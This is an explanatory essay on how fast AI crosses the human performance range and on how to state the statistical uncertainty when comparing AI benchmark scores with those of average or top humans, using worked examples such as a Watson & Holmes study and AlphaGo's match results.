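These times start from beginner level, and the time from average to best is shorter. In chess, AI gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or about 43 points a year. At that rate, it would have needed about 31 years to go from an average club player's 1500 to Kasparov's 2851. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives corresponding times of 18 years for limit poker and two years for image classification.

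*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) cites slow progress in games as a reason to expect that general AI would also take some time to get from minimal competence to the level of an AI researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the opposing view that all humans occupy a narrow band of possible intelligence, so AI would pass from the least to the most able of them very quickly. Its supporters point out that human brains are nearly identical in design.

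AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that people differ widely in performance despite their similar brains, but warns against inferring much from this about AI. Harmful mutations can make people's abilities vary no matter how hard it is to build a better mind. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve.

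Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of computing power added 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, while a very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggested about 300 points per doubling for people. Covering the 2,050 points from beginner to Kasparov would take 34 to 68 doublings at the chess programs' rate and about seven at the rate estimated from brains. The brain estimate relies on an unsupported guess about intelligence and chess skill, so it shows only that the speed could differ greatly between kinds of AI.

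Recent general-purpose models take 58 months to get from Average Human to Top Performer on the Policy Lab's trend line, about a tenth of the time that chess programs needed. The two human ranges differ, and the last part of the line was still a projection when the lab drew it, but AI had already gone from Average Human to Domain Expert in 29 months. At that pace, using the best human rather than a typical expert as the standard delays the forecast by about two and a half years. In chess, at 43 points a year, getting from a median professional rated between 2200 and 2500 to Kasparov's 2851 would have taken about 8 to 15 years.

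## Stating the uncertainty of a comparison

The score of the best humans is an estimate, but forecasts of when AI will pass it usually treat it as fixed. In an invented example, an AI model and twelve expert programmers attempt the same 100 tasks in November 2026. Each expert works alone, with up to two hours per task and no help from AI. The model solves 80 tasks. The experts solve 60 on average, and the best expert solves 74.

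The model's 6-point lead over the best expert could be wrong for several reasons, and the confidence interval researchers usually report with such a result accounts for only some of them.

| Source of error | What might have been different | Does the usual interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks | Another 100 tasks of the same kind | Yes |
| Variation between runs | The model's answers on a second attempt | Yes, together with the tasks |
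| Sample of people | Another twelve experts | Only if the researchers allow for it separately |
| Test conditions | The prompt, time limit, tools or pay | Rarely |
| Scoring | The grader or the answer key | Rarely |
| Choice of reference point | The average expert, the best one tested or the best in the field | No |

### Tasks and runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw to another, is then

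√(s(1 − s)/n)

for a share s of n tasks solved. For the model this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model would probably solve between 72% and 88% of the larger set.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a model programs better than people is about a skill, so it needs a wider interval to allow for sampling error from the choice of questions. A claim that AI can solve the remaining Millennium Prize Problems has no such error, because it is only about those problems.

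Since the model and the best expert attempted the same tasks, it is better to compare them task by task. Suppose that both solved 62 tasks and neither solved 8, while 18 fell only to the model and 12 only to the expert. If a and b are the shares that only one side solved, Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes

standard error of the lead = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

With a = 0.18 and b = 0.12, the standard error is 5.4 points and the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −5 to +17, so the expert could easily be the better programmer. If the model had solved 7 tasks that the expert failed, and the expert had solved 1 that the model failed, the lead would still have been 6 points, but the interval would have run from about +1 to +11. The two totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't calculate the interval from a report that gives only the totals.

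The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five, and people always solved either all of a group or none of it, the test would in effect have only 20 tasks, and the standard error of the model's score would be 9 points instead of 4. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. *EgoIntent* (2026), which compares people and models on short video clips, accounts for such groups by bootstrapping. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets from the 32 source videos, with some videos appearing more than once, and recalculated the gap between people and models each time. Drawing from the 320 individual clips would have made the result look more precise than it was.

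*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Running a model several times on the same questions measures only the first kind. Miller calculates that, if question difficulty is evenly spread, a second run removes a third of the total variance and unlimited runs remove only two-thirds. People can't repeat a test in the same way, because they remember their first attempt.

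The reported uncertainty can cover one side of a comparison much better than the other, as in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Each of its 15 models answered 200 questions three times, and the benchmark gives the standard deviation across those runs. Its human baseline is one volunteer, who had exactly one minute per question. The standard deviations don't measure how much the human score would vary between volunteers.

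### People, conditions and scoring

Even a carefully calculated interval may leave out variation among people. *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about what characters in stories believe, compares three human evaluations with 18 models. The people were more accurate than every model, and every interval for their lead was above zero. But the researchers calculated those intervals by resampling the 221 stories, and they warn that the intervals don't show how much results would vary across a broader human population.

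The choice of participants adds less uncertainty when there are more of them. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measures how differently 104 people and several models answer 100 puzzles that have more than one solution. The distance between people and GPT was 0.54 on a scale from 0 (the same mix of answers) to 1 (no overlap). Resampling the puzzles gave an interval of 0.51–0.57, and also resampling the people and the model's answers widened it only to 0.51–0.58.

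Adding tasks doesn't reduce errors from test conditions and scoring. A badly worded prompt, for example, affects the added tasks as much as the original ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which AI models judge the answers. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for choices such as the prompt and the judge, so the full errors were roughly two to three times as large.

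In the programming example, suppose that reasonable changes to the test conditions would typically shift the lead by 3 points and a different grader would shift it by 2. Independent errors combine as squares, so the total standard error is

√(5.4² + 3² + 2²) = 6.5 points,

and the interval for the lead becomes −7 to +19. That is only slightly wider than before, since the sample of tasks dominates. But suppose the test had 1,000 tasks with the same proportions solved. The usual interval would shrink to +3 to +9, which looks like a clear win for the model, while the full interval would be −2 to +14.

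This sum only suits errors that could favour either side. A time limit that is too short for people always favours the model, and widening the interval around the same lead doesn't correct that.

Errors in the answer key can also produce a lead that sampling error does not explain, and an interval around the score does not correct for them. In *HUME* (2025), which compares people with programs that represent text as numbers, the best model scored 75.4 at classifying emotions. People scored 45.8, with an interval of 32.6 to 59.7. But the human raters often disagreed with one another, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned quirks of the labels.

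### Watson & Holmes and the 98th percentile

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) measured several of these errors separately. It adapted the detective board game of the same name into a reasoning test with 37 questions about eleven cases. Players read an introduction, visited locations to collect clues, and updated their answers after each visit. They scored higher overall for a correct final answer and for reaching it early.

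Five computer science undergraduates at University College London scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, an average of 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, averaged 2.10 over five runs. Leelawat and Griffin placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human scores and GPT-4.1, an older model, at the 53rd.

| What Leelawat and Griffin resampled | GPT-5, 95% interval for its percentile | GPT-4.1, 95% interval for its percentile |
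|---|---|---|
| Runs of the model | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

For GPT-4.1, the full interval covers almost the entire human range. GPT-5's is narrower partly because percentiles compress differences at the top.

Five people are too few to measure a 98th percentile directly, so Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution. Their percentiles match a curve with a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, which puts GPT-5's score 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. But 0.31 is the standard deviation of these five students' scores alone. The usual correction for estimating a population's standard deviation from a sample raises it to 0.35 and puts GPT-5 at the 97th percentile. If the calculation also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the mean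 and standard deviation from five people, the chance that a sixth student would score below GPT-5 is about 92%.

Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the data support a much weaker conclusion. GPT-5 beat all five students, but by the same calculation as for an expert panel, up to 45% of the population they came from could still be better than GPT-5. Resampling doesn't solve this problem, because about a third of random resamples leave out the best student and none includes anyone better. The interval of 93 to 100 is therefore probably too narrow.

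The students responded to an advertisement that mentioned solving detective cases, so the percentile describes people like them rather than adults in general or professional detectives. Extrapolating from one group to a wider one can add a large error. When Romero and colleagues checked their extrapolations from a subgroup to a full sample, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test but 12 to 16 on the TIMSS school tests.

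The intervals also don't account for how the test conditions may have affected scores. Students who took 50% longer over a case scored 0.60 higher on average, nearly as much as GPT-5's lead of 0.67 over the average student. The extra time may not explain the difference, because slower students may have been more able or more motivated. But Leelawat and Griffin paid a bonus only to the best player on each case, and they suspect this discouraged players who saw little chance of winning.

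The scoring seems to be a smaller problem. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. On sample answers, it gave the same grade as a human marker 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.6% between two human markers. That check would not show whether GPT-4.1 graded its own answers too generously in the main test.

### Luck in the top score

In the programming example, the best expert's 74 probably overestimates that person's skill, because anyone who comes first out of twelve is likely to have been both good and lucky. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes the general problem that, among many estimates, the largest few tend to be well above their true values.

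Define an expert's true score as the share of tasks they would solve in an unlimited supply of similar ones. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points around the average of 60. The noise in a test of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about √(60 × 40/100), or 4.9 points. The variances are 36 for skill and 24 for noise, so skill accounts for 60% of the variation in observed scores. If both follow normal distributions, the best expert's expected true score is

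60 + (36/(36 + 24)) × (74 − 60) = 68.4.

About 8 points of the expert's 14-point lead over the average come from skill and 6 from luck. The expert's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 76. The calculation probably overestimates luck because it treats all tasks as equally hard. In a real test, everyone tends to fail the same difficult tasks, so luck affects the ranking less.

The top scorer may also not be the most skilled of the twelve. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in experiments, separates the gap between the winner's result and its own true value from the gap between that result and the true value of the best option. In the example, the top score of 74 is about 6 points above the top scorer's expected true score and about 4 points above 70, the average true score of the most skilled person in a panel of twelve like this one.

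Short or unreliable tests make the problem worse. Suppose another expert had time for only ten tasks and solved nine. That is 90%, but the noise in such a short test is about 15 points, so the same calculation gives an expected true score of only 64. The expert who scored 74 out of 100 is probably better. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue more generally that the most extreme results don't necessarily come from the most able people.

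An ordinary 95% interval around the best expert's score would run from 65 to 83. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, explain that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should when the data determined whom to report. They also prove that no interval can keep an exact 95% guarantee for a particular winner unless its expected width is infinite. A useful interval therefore has to use information from the other competitors, such as the experts' average and spread, which the calculation above uses.

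AI scores need the same correction when someone picks the best of many models. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%. The researchers drew smaller random sets of problems, ranked the models again on each, and measured how far each new leader's score exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the size of the smaller sets, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

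The simplest remedy is to test the leader again on new tasks. Xu and colleagues approximated this by using half of each benchmark to find the leader and the other half to score it. The leader's first score was off by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.7 after their correction. Researchers who recruit experts could hold back some tasks for a retest, though they would have to pay the best expert for a second session.

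### From the best of twelve to the best of 1,000

The corrected score of 68 describes the best expert on the panel, and a whole field would contain better ones. The expected best of 1,000 people is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which gives

60 + 3.24 × 6 = 79.4.

On the same test, the model is therefore about 12 points ahead of the best person tested and roughly level with the estimated best in a field of 1,000. Correcting for luck lowers the human score and allowing for people who didn't take part raises it, so making only the first correction would overstate the model's position in the field.

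The figure of 79 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the standard deviation of true scores, and twelve people give only a rough estimate of that. The example implies that their observed scores have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 5.5 to 13.2 for the standard deviation of observed scores in the population. After subtracting the test noise, the standard deviation of true scores could be between 2.5 and 12 points. The expected best of 1,000 experts could therefore range from 68 to almost 100.

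The upper end is unrealistic, since a normal curve extends past the maximum score of 100. Even so, a panel of twelve is too small to show whether the model is better than the best expert in the field. Recruiting more experts would narrow the range, as would other evidence about how much experts in that field differ. Giving the same twelve people more tasks would help less, because the main uncertainty is about the experts who weren't tested.

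### How little a short match proves

A match against a champion avoids the need to estimate the best person from a panel, but it often has very few games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The usual formula for the standard error would put AlphaGo's chance of winning a game between 45% and 115%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a sample this small needs an exact calculation.

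The exact interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning a game against Lee runs from about 28% to 99%. At the lower end, AlphaGo would win at least four games out of five only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would win four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In Elo terms, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to more than 800 points stronger.

| Result | 95% interval for the chance of winning a game |
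|---|---|
| 4–1 | 28% to 99% |
| 5–0 | 48% to 100% |
| 16–4 | 56% to 94% |
| 80–20 | 71% to 87% |

If two players were equal, a given one would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Even a 5–0 result would not quite have ruled out equality. Adding AlphaGo's 3–0 win over Ke Jie in 2017 gives seven wins in eight games and a lower limit of 47% on its chance of winning a game, but this total combines two versions of the program and two opponents.

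AlphaGo was very probably the stronger player, but the five game results are a small part of the evidence. Stronger programs can now evaluate every move of the match, which gives hundreds of measurements instead of five.

### Ways of reporting the result

An interval shows how large the lead might be as well as whether it exists, but readers tend to assume it covers every source of error. Leelawat and Griffin's abstract puts the best models in roughly the top 5% of people, while their conclusion puts them in the top 14%, with 95% confidence. The second figure is safer to quote because it comes from the lower end of the interval, but it still accounts only for error from runs, questions and students.

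Most readers want to know the probability that the model exceeds a stated limit. Calculating it requires an assumption about what was plausible before the test. If every winning chance was equally plausible beforehand, AlphaGo's 4–1 result gives an 89% probability that it was the stronger player. Someone who had good reason to doubt the program beforehand would get a lower probability. The probability also does not show the size of a lead, since a very large test could give 99% even if the model led by only one point.

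The third option is to repeat the comparison for several reference points. The next table does this for the programming example. Its figures are approximate and account for the uncertainty from sampling tasks and, in the first and last rows, from sampling experts. The probabilities assume no prior view of how good the model is.

| Human reference point | Human score | Model's lead, points | 95% interval | Probability that the model is better |
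|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 60 | 20 | +11 to +29 | Over 99.9% |
| Best of the twelve, as observed | 74 | 6 | −5 to +17 | 86% |
| Best of the twelve, corrected for luck | 68 | 12 | +1 to +22 | 98% |
| Estimated best of 1,000 | 79 | 1 | −9 to +10 | 55% |

The lead varies by 19 points depending on the reference point, which is more than the sampling error in any row. The probability in the last row is the least robust result because it assumes that the standard deviation of true scores is exactly 6 points. It would be 78% if the standard deviation were 5 points and 30% if it were 7, so reporting a single probability would hide how much it depends on that assumption.

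The interval is the best main result because it requires the fewest assumptions. The range across reference points should go beside it. A probability is useful for a specific decision if the report also states the limit and the assumptions behind it.

Existing advice covers parts of this. Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and the paired difference with every comparison. ExecutiveGov reports that draft guidance from NIST's AI centre tells evaluators to make qualified claims and to avoid generalising a benchmark result beyond its intended scope. Wei and colleagues' checklist adds details of the people and how researchers recruited them. For the invented test, a claim that meets these standards fits into one sentence:

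In November 2026, the model solved 80 of 100 programming tasks in one attempt each. Twelve expert programmers worked on the same tasks alone and without AI, for up to two hours per task, and the best of them solved 74. The model therefore led by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −5 to +17. This interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of experts.
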